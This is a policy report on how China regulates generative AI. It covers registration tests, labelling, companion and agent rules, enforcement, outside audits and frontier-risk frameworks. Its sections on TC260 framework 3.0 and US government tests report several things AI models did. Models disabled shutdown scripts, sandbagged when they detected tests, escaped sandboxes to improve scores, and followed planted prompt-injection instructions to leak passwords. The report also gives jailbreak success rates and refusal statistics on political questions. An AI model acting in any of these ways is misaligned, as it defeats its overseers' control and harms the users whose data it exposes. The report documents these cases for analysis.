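The company also writes at least 2,000 test questions and updates them every month. They cover 31 types of risk, such as inciting subversion of the state, age discrimination, revealing trade secrets and invading privacy. Testers select at least 1,000 of the questions to put to the model, and at least 90% of its answers must be free of all 31 risks. The model has to reach 90% twice, once with people judging the answers and once with software.

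Another test measures which questions the model refuses to answer. The developer prepares at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, and testers draw 300 or more from each set. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The second set must include questions about China's system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", so a developer can't pass by making the chatbot refuse to talk about China and has to make it answer in a way that the authorities accept.

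A single pass mark for 31 risks can hide a serious weakness. The standard requires at least 50 questions on each kind of political or discriminatory content, but only 20 on each of the others, one of which is endangering someone's physical or mental health. If a bank of 2,000 questions contains the minimum of 20 on that danger, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about

1,000 × 20 / 2,000 = 10.

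A model that gave a harmful answer to all ten would lose one percentage point and could still pass comfortably. None of the 31 categories names loss of control, or help with biological or chemical weapons.

The company can do much of this testing itself, but officials have also done some. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that the CAC was questioning models from ByteDance, Alibaba and smaller developers, in a process that could take months. An employee of one company told the paper that its model had failed the first time and that the reason wasn't very clear. Registration can delay a product. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but did not open it to the general public until 31 August, after regulators had cleared it. Companies that build an app on another company's registered model have a simpler procedure.

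### After launch

Since September 2025 the chatbot has also had to label what it produces. The rules require explicit labels, which a person can see or hear, and implicit ones, which are stored in the file's data (Loeb & Loeb, 2025). When somebody uploads the file to a social media platform, the platform must check for the implicit label and tell viewers what it finds. A user can ask the provider for a copy without the explicit label if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it and the provider keeps a record for at least six months. Investigators can use that record to trace the copy, but it won't stop a dishonest user from posting the copy without adding a label.

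A company that runs a chatbot must give users a way to complain and set a time limit for dealing with complaints. It also needs staff to monitor the service. Under the TC260 standard, it has to check what users type and warn them that it will suspend anyone who repeatedly enters forbidden material.

Regulators can warn a company that breaks the generative AI measures and order it to correct the problem. If the company refuses or the violation is serious, they can suspend the service, according to PwC's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Larger fines come from other laws. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 allow fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for the most serious violations.

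The same amendments add the Cybersecurity Law's first mention of AI. The new article commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure, and to monitoring risks more closely. It sets no test that a developer must pass. Rimjhim Singh reported in Business Standard that a spokesman for the legislature described the role of the draft amendments as a "guiding principle".

### Companions and agents

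A chatbot that also acts as a friend or lover comes under measures on "human-like interaction services" that took effect on 15 July 2026. These ban virtual partners and virtual family members for minors, and require a parent's consent before a child under 14 uses other companion services. The provider must not encourage emotional dependence, must remind users every two hours how long they have been talking, and must contact a guardian or emergency contact if a user appears suicidal. It must also assess the service for safety before launch and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, as Latham & Watkins describe.

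In December 2025 the government proposed a stricter draft, which would have required a human to take over the conversation in an emergency such as a suicide threat, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), from Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China. The final text requires only "necessary intervention measures". Regulators also narrowed the rules to services with continuous emotional interaction, which exempts tutoring bots and work assistants, but they strengthened the protection of children.

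The companion measures had a larger effect than their fines would suggest. The fines run from 10,000 to 200,000 yuan, or roughly $1,500 to $30,000. ByteDance, whose 2024 revenue was reportedly about $155 billion, takes in the maximum every six seconds. The measures do not ban virtual partners for adults, but *Crackdown on AI Lovers Ignites Heartbreak in China* (Siu, Osawa and Yang) reported that ByteDance and other companies removed companions from their apps altogether. They may have found this cheaper than checking every user's age, or they may have been guessing what regulators would want next. Li Linlin, aged 24, lost her AI boyfriend that summer after exchanging about 700,000 words with him over two years, according to *‘I still miss him’* (Fu, 2026).

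The government has so far issued policy guidance on AI agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) translates the document, which the CAC and two other agencies released on 8 May 2026. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls the document "guidelines", and much of the text lists what officials should study or develop. Geopolitechs sums up the approach as "deploy first, govern along the way". The agencies want developers to separate the decisions that only a user may make, those that an agent may make with permission, and those it may make alone. They propose registration, testing and product recalls for agents in sensitive industries, but mostly self-assessment for agents in offices and entertainment.

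### The AI law that has not arrived

China has no general AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, planned in both 2023 and 2024 to prepare a draft for the legislature. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan notes, in a commentary translated by Geopolitechs (2025), that the council dropped the bill from its 2025 plan and instead made a vaguer promise to advance legislation for AI's sound development.

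The signals since then have been mixed. In March 2026 Zhao Leji, who heads the legislature's Standing Committee, promised more research on AI legislation, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026). State media then carried one article saying that conditions were "not ripe" for a unified law and another calling such a law inadvisable because it would be too rigid for a fast-moving technology. In May the State Council said it would accelerate comprehensive AI legislation, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). In early November officials still described the legislation as planned, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of other news reports.

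Three groups of Chinese legal scholars have written model AI laws. AI Safety in China describes the latest, a 13-page draft from Nanjing University that would ban large-scale unlawful surveillance and limit the state's own use of AI. Officials don't have to adopt any of it, but the draft shows that Chinese scholars can publicly propose that AI law should restrain the government as well as companies.

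### Whom the rules leave out

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* apply to services for the public in mainland China. Under Article 2, companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the domestic public "shall not be subject to the provisions of these Measures" (Davis Wright Tremaine's translation).

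Under this clause, a laboratory can train a model, test it and use it internally without registering it under the measures, as can a bank that builds an assistant only for its staff. The measures do not cover military and most other state use, because a ministry or an army that runs its own system is not serving the public. They also do not protect people abroad. A Chinese company that offers a chatbot only to foreigners is outside their scope, and so, arguably, is one that only publishes an open-weight model for others to run.

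PwC notes that the draft rules applied to anyone who "develops and uses" generative AI products to serve the public, and that the final text removed the reference to developing them. The final text also no longer covered services that reach the public only indirectly.

The narrower scope matters a lot for loss of control, because the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins of 2026 all happened during tests. If a Chinese laboratory ran the same experiments on an unreleased model, the generative AI measures would not apply, although general cybersecurity and criminal law still would. The scope makes little difference to ordinary censorship, since an unreleased model can't spread forbidden opinions to the public.

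In spring 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other bodies issued measures that require universities, research institutes and companies to set up AI ethics committees, according to AI Safety in China. A committee must review any project that may pose ethical risks before work begins, and experts must further review certain high-risk projects. These measures could provide a check on research, which the generative AI measures do not. But an institution may use its own committee, and in April official institutes were still planning the standards for how committees should assess risk.

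The United States has a similar gap, as no federal law requires developers to register or test models before using them internally. California has gone somewhat further since January 2026 with SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety procedures, report serious incidents and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally. Neither SB 53 nor China's measures place inspectors inside laboratories.

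### What regulators have done

The CAC counted 302 registered generative AI services by the end of 2024, 346 by the end of March 2025 and more than 700 by the end of 2025. These figures show that the procedure can handle hundreds of services and doesn't stop companies from launching products. They are weaker evidence of quality, because the CAC names the services that pass but does not publish their test scores or the number that fail.

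The CAC also runs campaigns against particular abuses. One that began in April 2025 had targets that included face-swapping tools, unregistered AI products and lessons in making deceptive videos. In June the CAC announced that it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, removed over 960,000 pieces of illegal content and taken action against about 3,700 accounts. In spring 2026 the authorities removed more than 98,000 accounts over unlabelled AI content, according to the OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026), an AI-written summary in the organisation's incident database.

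All of these figures come from the authorities, and outsiders have no way to audit them. They also don't show how many violators there were in total, so the 98,000 accounts caught breaking the labelling rules could be nearly all of them or a tiny fraction. Campaigns give officials a reason to report big numbers quickly, which favours deleting accounts over the harder work of finding out whether a model is safe.

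The CAC has also acted against large companies. On 28 April 2026 it announced that inspections had found labelling failures in three ByteDance products: the video editor CapCut, the character app Catbox and the image and video generator Dreamina. The CAC summoned their operators, according to *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026). It accused them of breaching the Cybersecurity Law, the generative AI measures and the labelling rules (TechNode, 2026).

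According to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026), the penalties included warnings and orders to correct the failures, and regulators also punished the individuals responsible. The regulators did not say how, and Reuters' *China’s cyberspace regulator warns ByteDance apps, website over AI-content labelling* (2026) noted the absence of details. The case is hard to judge because the regulator was willing to embarrass one of China's most important AI companies in public, but the punishment may have been trivial. The case also shows that ByteDance, despite its lawyers and engineers, was still not complying nearly eight months after the rules took effect. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) says enforcement has intensified this year and names labelling as one of the reasons.

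### Prison for a chatbot

The two developers of a small app called Alien Chat received by far the harshest known punishment. They launched it in 2023 as an emotional companion built on a foreign AI model. It operated without a security assessment or registration, according to *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* (Zhang, 2026). Police detained the pair in April 2024, when the app had 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of whom had paid.

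The court examined 12,495 chats from 150 paying users and found obscene material in 3,618 (29%), according to The Star's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026). Paying users may have been more likely than others to want such chats. In September 2025, the court sentenced one developer to four years in prison and the other to 18 months for producing pornographic material for profit. The judges held that the two had rewritten the model's instructions to get around its ethical limits.

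On appeal, the defence lawyer Zhou Xiaoyang argued that his client had only wanted to make the model more intelligent and better at meeting users' emotional needs, but he acknowledged that the instructions told the model to expect "explicit sexual content". He said the chats were private, that users had led them in that direction, and that a warning would have been enough for a start-up in such a new field. Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, questioned why the court should convict the people who supplied the tool when the users had not been charged. Another Chinese analyst, who did not want to be named, answered that a service designed to provide explicit material endangers society even if every chat is private.

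The appeal court adjourned in January 2026 to wait for expert opinions. *Calls grow to curb obscene content generated by AI* (Cao, 2026) reported that what appears to be the same case was still under appeal in April. Courts have also convicted people who sold tools and tutorials for making AI pornography, according to the OECD's *AI Systems Used for Large-Scale Production and Distribution of Obscene Content* (2026).

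The prosecution relied on an ordinary pornography offence rather than on any of the AI rules. The Beijing News, cited by The Star, found that some developers responded by lengthening their lists of banned words, strengthening their filters and inviting users to try to break them. But the precedent is narrow, and China is not publicly known to have prosecuted a developer for skipping tests for biological-weapon or cyber-attack risks.

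### Tests from outside

Foreign researchers can't see a company's registration file, but they can question its chatbot, and most have asked about politics. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan of Stanford University and Xu Xu of Princeton put 145 questions on Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, and repeated them many times. They found that DeepSeek's model refused 36% of the questions and Baidu's 32%, while the models from OpenAI and Meta refused less than 3%. When the Chinese models did answer, their replies were shorter and less accurate. One described Liu Xiaobo, the Chinese dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

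A possible innocent explanation is that Chinese developers train their models on text from an already censored internet. Pan and Xu tested this by asking the questions in both Chinese and English. The developer's country made more difference than the language, which suggests that the training text is only part of the reason.

The 36% refusal rate in Pan and Xu's study doesn't necessarily show poor compliance with the TC260 standard, because the standard's 95% applies to questions that the authorities want the model to refuse. Pan and Xu may have asked many questions that the authorities want it to answer with the approved account. A study that counts only refusals will therefore miss some of the state's control over answers. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined the content of answers and found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese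 government narratives four times as often as American models did. That finding needs more support than Pan and Xu's because the center belongs to a rival government, though both point in the same direction.

Political limits persist even where Chinese law does not apply. When users abroad downloaded DeepSeek's R1 and ran it on their own computers, it still refused to discuss politically sensitive subjects because DeepSeek had trained it to. But retraining can remove these limits. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to discuss those subjects.

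There is much less outside evidence about the rest of the rules. Nobody appears to have published a large independent audit of how often Chinese services label their output, answer complaints or repeat their safety tests after an update, as the TC260 standard requires. The standard's translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) doubt that China can enforce the more stringent parts, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly, but this is only a prediction. Anyone with a Chinese phone number could check some compliance, for example by generating a thousand images and counting how many are labelled.

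### Public safety or political control?

Much in the rules supports Yaqiu Wang's view that Beijing's idea of AI safety centres on protecting the regime. The TC260 list of risks includes content that harms the "national image" alongside terrorism. The regulator that approves chatbots also censors the internet. A company has to prepare at least 50 questions about each political danger but only 20 about threats to a person's health.

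Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace accepts that information control is a central aim of the rules, but in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023) he points out that the 2022 algorithm rules also protect delivery workers from punishing schedules and consumers from unfair pricing. He also argues that Chinese officials are learning skills and building tools, such as the algorithm registry, that they could reuse for other purposes. CSET observed that TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, the 2024 forerunner of the current standard, covers some risks that worry regulators everywhere, such as algorithmic bias and leaks of personal data, and others that are specific to Chinese censorship.

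The companion measures fit Sheehan's reading better than Wang's. They contain the usual list of banned political content, but a government concerned only with its own survival would have little reason to make companies remind people how long they have been talking to an AI companion, or to require help for suicidal users. The same methods can also serve both political control and user safety. A filter that blocks criticism of the party can block instructions for self-harm, and a company that can test a model against 2,000 questions could add 200 about pathogens. But Wang's argument does establish that nobody outside the government can require those questions.

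Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, thinks the rules are less strict than both readings assume. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, she argues that the generative AI measures offer the public little protection and have mainly encouraged the industry. The draft of April 2023 would have made companies guarantee that their training data were accurate, retrain a model within three months if it produced forbidden content, and pay fines of up to 100,000 yuan. After companies and experts objected, regulators softened or removed all three provisions. In her account, the final text was a signal to investors and local officials that Beijing wanted the industry to grow. The agencies that enforce it answer to leaders who want the same thing, so they have reason to be lenient. She warns that this leniency could leave regulators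 far behind the technology until an accident happens.

Events since then mostly support her. Regulators also softened the companion rules, issued only guidance on agents and delayed the AI law. In November 2026 the National Data Administration proposed letting AI companies reduce or escape liability for harmful output if they had obeyed the law and taken reasonable precautions, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展* (2026), a report from Hong Kong. Many legal systems have such a defence, and it can give companies a reason to take precautions, though it is also what an industry would ask for.

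However, Zhang's argument that the system is lenient doesn't fit the treatment of Alien Chat's developers, or explain why chatbots are so reliably cautious about Tiananmen. Enforcement seems to be strict where a product breaks political or sexual taboos, moderate where it misleads the public, and light where strictness would slow the industry down. Companies know this, so a developer with limited time before a launch will spend it preventing the failures that lead to police action.

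A recent export rule makes it harder to blame the gaps in China's AI rules on a lack of state power. On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce proposed adding 40 technologies, many of them in AI, to its list of restricted exports. The list is still a draft, but since that day companies have had to register before selling any of the 40 abroad, licensing them to foreigners or passing control of them to a foreign owner, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The duty applies to the technology itself, so it can cover a model that the public has never used. A similar safety rule would be harder to write, because officials can recognise a sale more easily than a dangerous capability. But they could at least require laboratories to register their most powerful models before using them internally, to check their safety, and they have not yet done so.

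## What does China do about the most severe AI risks?

The tests that Chinese regulators set for public chatbots do not check whether a model would help a user make a pathogen or resist a command to shut down. Severe risks like these include help with biological, chemical or major cyber attacks, as well as loss of control. Chinese officials write about such risks in more detail every year, but so far mostly in non-binding documents.

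### Three frameworks

TC260, the committee that drafted the chatbot tests, has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) was meant to put Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative into practice. It sorted dangers into flaws in the technology, harms from its use, and indirect effects on society such as lost jobs. It mentioned severe risks only briefly. According to the summary in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, these risks included AI helping malicious people learn about nuclear, biological or chemical weapons and, in an extreme case, becoming self-aware and escaping human control. Geopolitechs likened this version to a "declaration" of principles.

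Version 2.0, from September 2025, was more practical. It made over 30 recommendations covering each stage from research to everyday use, including that developers be able to restore earlier versions of a model and that systems have kill switches. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described it as a comprehensive account of how technical experts and policy advisers in China understand AI risks.

TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September, ten days before Xi met Trump at the White House. The first framework discussed a hypothetical self-aware machine, but version 3.0 describes things that models have reportedly done. Some kept working after a user told them to stop, by altering or disabling the shutdown script. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done. Models also broke out of isolated test environments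 and into real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 doesn't name the models, but the break-ins closely resemble those that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that summer.

The preface to version 3.0 adds that AI is beginning to improve itself, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will exceed what they can foresee and control. The framework also calls for work on shared rules for catastrophic risks. But in the same passage, TC260 makes promoting AI innovation the first priority.

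The framework also defines safety risks very broadly. It includes foreign export controls, because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* (2026), a South Korean commentary, notes that the risks also include threats to the state's ideology and to cultural diversity. Version 3.0 covers both loss of human control and threats to social order, so the commentary oversimplifies when it concludes that the United States worries about technology escaping human control while China worries about it escaping the order of state and society. Still, this contrast explains why an official who promises "AI safety" may have something other than severe risks in mind.

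Version 3.0 is most specific about AI agents. According to OhmyNews, it recommends that organisations give each agent its own identity and as few permissions as possible, have a person approve high-risk operations, and cancel the agent's credentials when they retire it. The commentary compares this to how a company hires, supervises and dismisses staff. The framework also proposes five grades of risk and "sandboxes" in which companies can test new products under supervision, with some protection from liability.

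Companies can ignore all of this advice without breaking the law, as the technology analyst Poe Zhao points out in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. Under the framework, he says, developers should check safety during training, but no independent evaluator has an enforceable right to watch them. Regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind a public service, but no outsider has a continuing place inside the laboratory. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed giving outside evaluators such a place in American laboratories, but, as Zhao notes, this is not US regulation.

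The frameworks still matter because TC260's advice can develop into national standards. Its 2024 safety requirements for chatbots became the standard that now supports registration. The CAC also guided the drafting of version 3.0, and its technical centre took part, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). But the first framework mentioned weapons knowledge and loss of control two years ago, and the list of 31 risks in the registration tests still doesn't mention either.

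In late 2025 the central government also issued a white paper that discussed the danger of combining AI with chemicals that have both civilian and military uses. It appears to be the first policy document directly from the central government to do so, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. In September 2026 the CAC warned about loss of control and the risks of AI in biology, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported. The CAC's warning matters more than a standards committee's because the CAC can keep a product off the market, but a warning alone does not require developers to test for anything.

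### The institutions

Britain and the United States have government institutes that test advanced models for dangerous abilities. China's declared counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in Paris in February 2025 alongside an international summit. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that CnAISDA's main function was to represent China abroad. It did not appear to be set up to test models itself.

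CnAISDA is a coalition of existing institutions and is called a "network" in Chinese. Its members include the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Tsinghua University, whose address and telephone number it uses. Its well-connected leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council. But in 2025 the association had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. An official of the state planning agency had confirmed that the government backed it, though its exact relationship to the government was unclear.

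A foreign government that talks to CnAISDA will therefore meet people who understand severe risks and can reach China's leaders but can't order a company to delay a model. Singer and his colleagues suspect that Beijing supports the association largely because it wants a part in international discussions, though they also think many of the experts involved are sincerely worried. International prestige may give these experts more influence within China. CnAISDA's founding document goes further than China's binding rules by calling for early-warning thresholds for AI that could threaten humanity's existence. In 2025, Geopolitechs expected a new World AI Cooperation Organization, which China was promoting, to take over much of CnAISDA's international role.

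CnAISDA's members do the technical work. The most important member for severe risks is the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing the risks of the most advanced models. The framework requires developers to test for extreme dangers before releasing a model, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, but the laboratory can't impose this requirement on other companies.

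The two organisations also published test results for Chinese and foreign models, sorting the models into green, yellow and red zones. They put none in the red zone, but for biological and chemical risks they could not rule out that most belonged in yellow. AI Frontiers called the work a significant step forward for China and noted that the laboratory had used Inspect, the British institute's testing software. Shared software makes it easier for foreigners to repeat a test. The laboratory also develops its own models, so it is not a neutral judge of the field.

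In spring 2026 the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, became chair of a new group whose vice-chairs come from bodies with closer ties to the state. These bodies include China's national cyber emergency centre, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and a state centre that evaluates the security of information technology. At the group's first meeting Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. If China ever makes tests for severe risks compulsory, these organisations will probably run them.

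Another vice-chair comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. CAICT tests models and runs the secretariat of the country's AI industry alliance, so it has to work with companies it might one day need to criticise. Singer and his colleagues say that some Chinese institutes test for dangerous chemistry as well as for damage to China's image, but that the quality of these tests is sometimes unclear. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) says that defences against AI risks are still at an exploratory stage and that AI is harder to evaluate than earlier technology.

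### What 17 companies promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments from the industry alliance. They promised to organise safety teams, test their models and be more open about the results. AI Frontiers notes that the text closely follows the commitments that developers from several countries made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Those developers had promised to publish, among other things, the level of risk they would consider intolerable and what they would do if a model came close to it.

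CAICT and its partners announced a revised version of the commitments in July 2025, under CnAISDA's name. It added clauses on international cooperation and on the risks of the most advanced AI. CAICT said it would work with the signatories to put the commitments into practice through disclosure and testing (汪, 2025, *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布*). Disclosure and testing would have given outsiders something to check, but CAICT set no deadline or penalty.

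The early record was poor. AI Frontiers wrote in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. DeepSeek did not sign the July 2025 version. That is a bad sign, since it was then China's best-known AI developer, but a signature would have proved little. In September 2025 DeepSeek published a paper on its R1 model in the journal *Nature* that included safety tests, and warned there that anyone could retrain the open model and weaken its protections. DeepSeek therefore disclosed something useful without signing, while some of the signatories may have disclosed nothing.

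Conduct has improved since then, at least in cybersecurity. In August 2026 the Beijing company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model that was nearly as good at hacking as American AI, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai said it had used GLM models to find 2,436 weaknesses in 269 open-source software projects, including parts of the Linux operating system. Because this ability could also help criminals, Z.ai delayed publishing the model's weights (its trained parameters) and limited the most sensitive hacking features to security partners it had vetted.

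Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. This is better evidence than a pledge because developers who want to download models could turn to a rival while Z.ai waited. But the company may also have enjoyed the publicity, and nobody outside it set the length of the delay or the results that would have stopped the release.

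Other companies have taken smaller steps. By October 2026 Concordia AI had reported that ByteDance had set up a new safety department and that Moonshot AI's Kimi had restrictions on offensive hacking. It also described how DeepSeek tries to stop agents from "reward hacking", or earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in a task instead of doing it. Colville also noted in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that ByteDance was expanding its safety tests. These companies are at least spending money on the problem, but it is harder to tell what they would do if a test went badly shortly before a launch.

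American companies have published more about how they handle severe risks, but they too decide for themselves when to stop. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government access to an advanced model for up to 30 days before release. GCSP notes that the order focuses on cybersecurity and rejects compulsory licensing. Developers in both countries can therefore release a model that has alarmed their own testers, although in China a public chatbot must first pass the CAC's tests on other subjects.

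### What outside tests have found

Concordia AI runs the most regular published tests of Chinese models for severe risks. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform began by tracking 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, in four areas: cyber attacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* explains that developers' own assessments follow no common standard and that nobody independently verifies them. Concordia AI's risk index combines measures of how capable a model is in a dangerous field and how well its safeguards work, so a model's index can rise because it has become more capable, even if its safeguards have not changed.

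In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse had improved while safety against loss of control had stagnated. One likely reason is that misuse is easier to work on. A developer can write a list of dangerous requests, train the model to refuse them and count the refusals. Chinese companies already do this for political questions. Loss of control is harder to test because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test, as version 3.0 of the TC260 framework warns.

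In August, Concordia AI announced that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Some of the increase may reflect a change of method, because Concordia had launched a new version of the platform on 19 July. The platform also covers developers outside China, so a worldwide rise does not prove that Chinese companies are careless.

The harshest comparison comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, which in September 2025 published tests of three DeepSeek models and leading American ones. In one experiment, the testers gave AI agents ordinary tasks and hid malicious instructions in the material the agents had to read. Agents built on R1-0528, which the center considered DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as the American agents to follow those instructions. In the simulation,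 the DeepSeek agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and handed over users' passwords.

In another experiment, the testers made plainly harmful requests using a common "jailbreak", wording designed to get around a model's safeguards. R1-0528 complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. But both experiments measured how easily people can misuse or hijack a model, not how likely it is to escape its developer's control.

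The gap looked smaller in Cisco's January 2025 test, where Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and OpenAI's GPT-4o did almost as badly as the original R1. But OpenAI's newer o1-preview blocked all but 26% of the harmful requests, so at least one American model was already much harder to misuse. Cisco and the center used different questions and attack methods, so their percentages can't be compared directly. The center's results are more than a year old. DeepSeek has released new models since, and other Chinese companies' models may do better or worse.

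Each tester has its own interests. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who oversees the center, used its results to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Concordia AI is based in Beijing, works with the Shanghai AI Laboratory and needs good relations with Chinese officials and companies. It also exists to draw attention to AI risk, so it has little reason to play the danger down. Concordia AI has published these unwelcome findings from inside China, which is some reassurance about its independence. Because DeepSeek publishes its weights, anyone who doubts the American figures can repeat the tests on the same models, which is impossible once a company withdraws a closed model.

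### Models that nobody can recall

A company that keeps a model on its own computers can watch how customers use it, block those who abuse it, and repair a fault for everyone at once. It loses these powers over copies that people download. Users can retrain a copy to remove its refusals. Perplexity did this with R1's political limits, and the same method works for refusals about weapons or hacking. Z.ai conceded that it would not be able to control how people modified GLM-5.3 once the weights were public. Version 3.0 of the TC260 framework says that others can strip the safeguards from any open model and that no single update can reach every copy.

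Open-weight models are a direct test of China's promise to keep AI under human control. Even if Beijing meant its promise, it can't control copies of a model after publication, so it would have to stop a dangerous model before then. So far, it has let companies publish some of their strongest models.

There are still serious arguments for allowing open models. TC260 points out that outsiders can hardly check how a closed model's safeguards work. Open models also help defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, the safeguards on the leading American models treated the work as hacking and blocked it. The company used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios. Whether the benefits outweigh the dangers depends on the model. One that helps a small firm find faults in its software may be worth the risk, but it is much harder to think of a benefit that would justify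 publishing one that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen.

Beijing also has political reasons to allow open releases. About 70% of the modified models on Hugging Face now build on Chinese originals, according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. By releasing models openly, Chinese companies have won users and influence that they might never have gained with closed products. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium thinks only a major security incident could change Beijing's mind. She adds that China's behaviour during COVID-19 suggests it would then stop open releases without sharing what had happened. Other countries would still have the models already released, but less information about what was wrong with them.

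### What the export controls would change

The draft export controls of 16 October 2026 are the first sign that Beijing may want a say before publication. The draft lists 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, and would ban the export of some and require a licence for others. It was open for comment until 15 November (Shivam, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, 2026). A source told Reuters that officials might approve the controls before the end of the year (CNews, *Китай ограничит вывоз технологий*, 2026).

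| What a company wants to export | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| AI that is very good at running malicious code, evading defences, escaping test environments and copying itself | Ban |
| Advanced agents for the military, core government work or critical infrastructure | Ban |
| The weights or source code of a frontier model | Licence |
| AI that finds and exploits weaknesses in software | Licence |
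| Open-source technology that is already public | Exempt |
| Access to a model through a website, an app or a programming interface | Largely exempt |

A model counts as frontier if it has at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, or ranks among the world's top ten on some recognised measure. ChinaTalk found four Chinese models above the size threshold but none above the training threshold. The most calculations used to train any of them was about 2 × 10²⁵, a fifth of that threshold. The top-ten test is the broadest, because rankings differ and the measures include usage and efficiency as well as performance. A developer could avoid the size threshold by building a model just below it, but would find it harder to stay out of every ranking.

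The draft's most interesting entry for severe risks is the ban on exporting AI that can escape test environments and copy itself. Those abilities would make a loss of control dangerous, and the draft attaches a legal consequence to them, which none of the TC260 frameworks does. Someone would have to test for these abilities to apply the ban. If regulators develop such tests for exports, they could also use them on AI within China.

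Under the draft, a company could still build a model that the ban covers and run it inside China, where an escape would be just as dangerous. The controls restrict who receives the technology. A commerce ministry spokesperson said they aimed to prevent misuse and "ensure that AI remains under human control", and mentioned attacks on infrastructure and government systems, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). ChinaTalk's analysts see the controls on frontier models mainly as protection for intellectual property, and those on hacking as protection for the state. They note that Xi treats the two as a single problem, so the wording alone will not show which motive is stronger.

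The exemption for technology already in the public domain may even do some harm at first. ChinaTalk points out that it gives companies a reason to publish large models before the controls take effect. A developer rushing to beat that deadline has less time for a delay like the one Z.ai chose for GLM-5.3.

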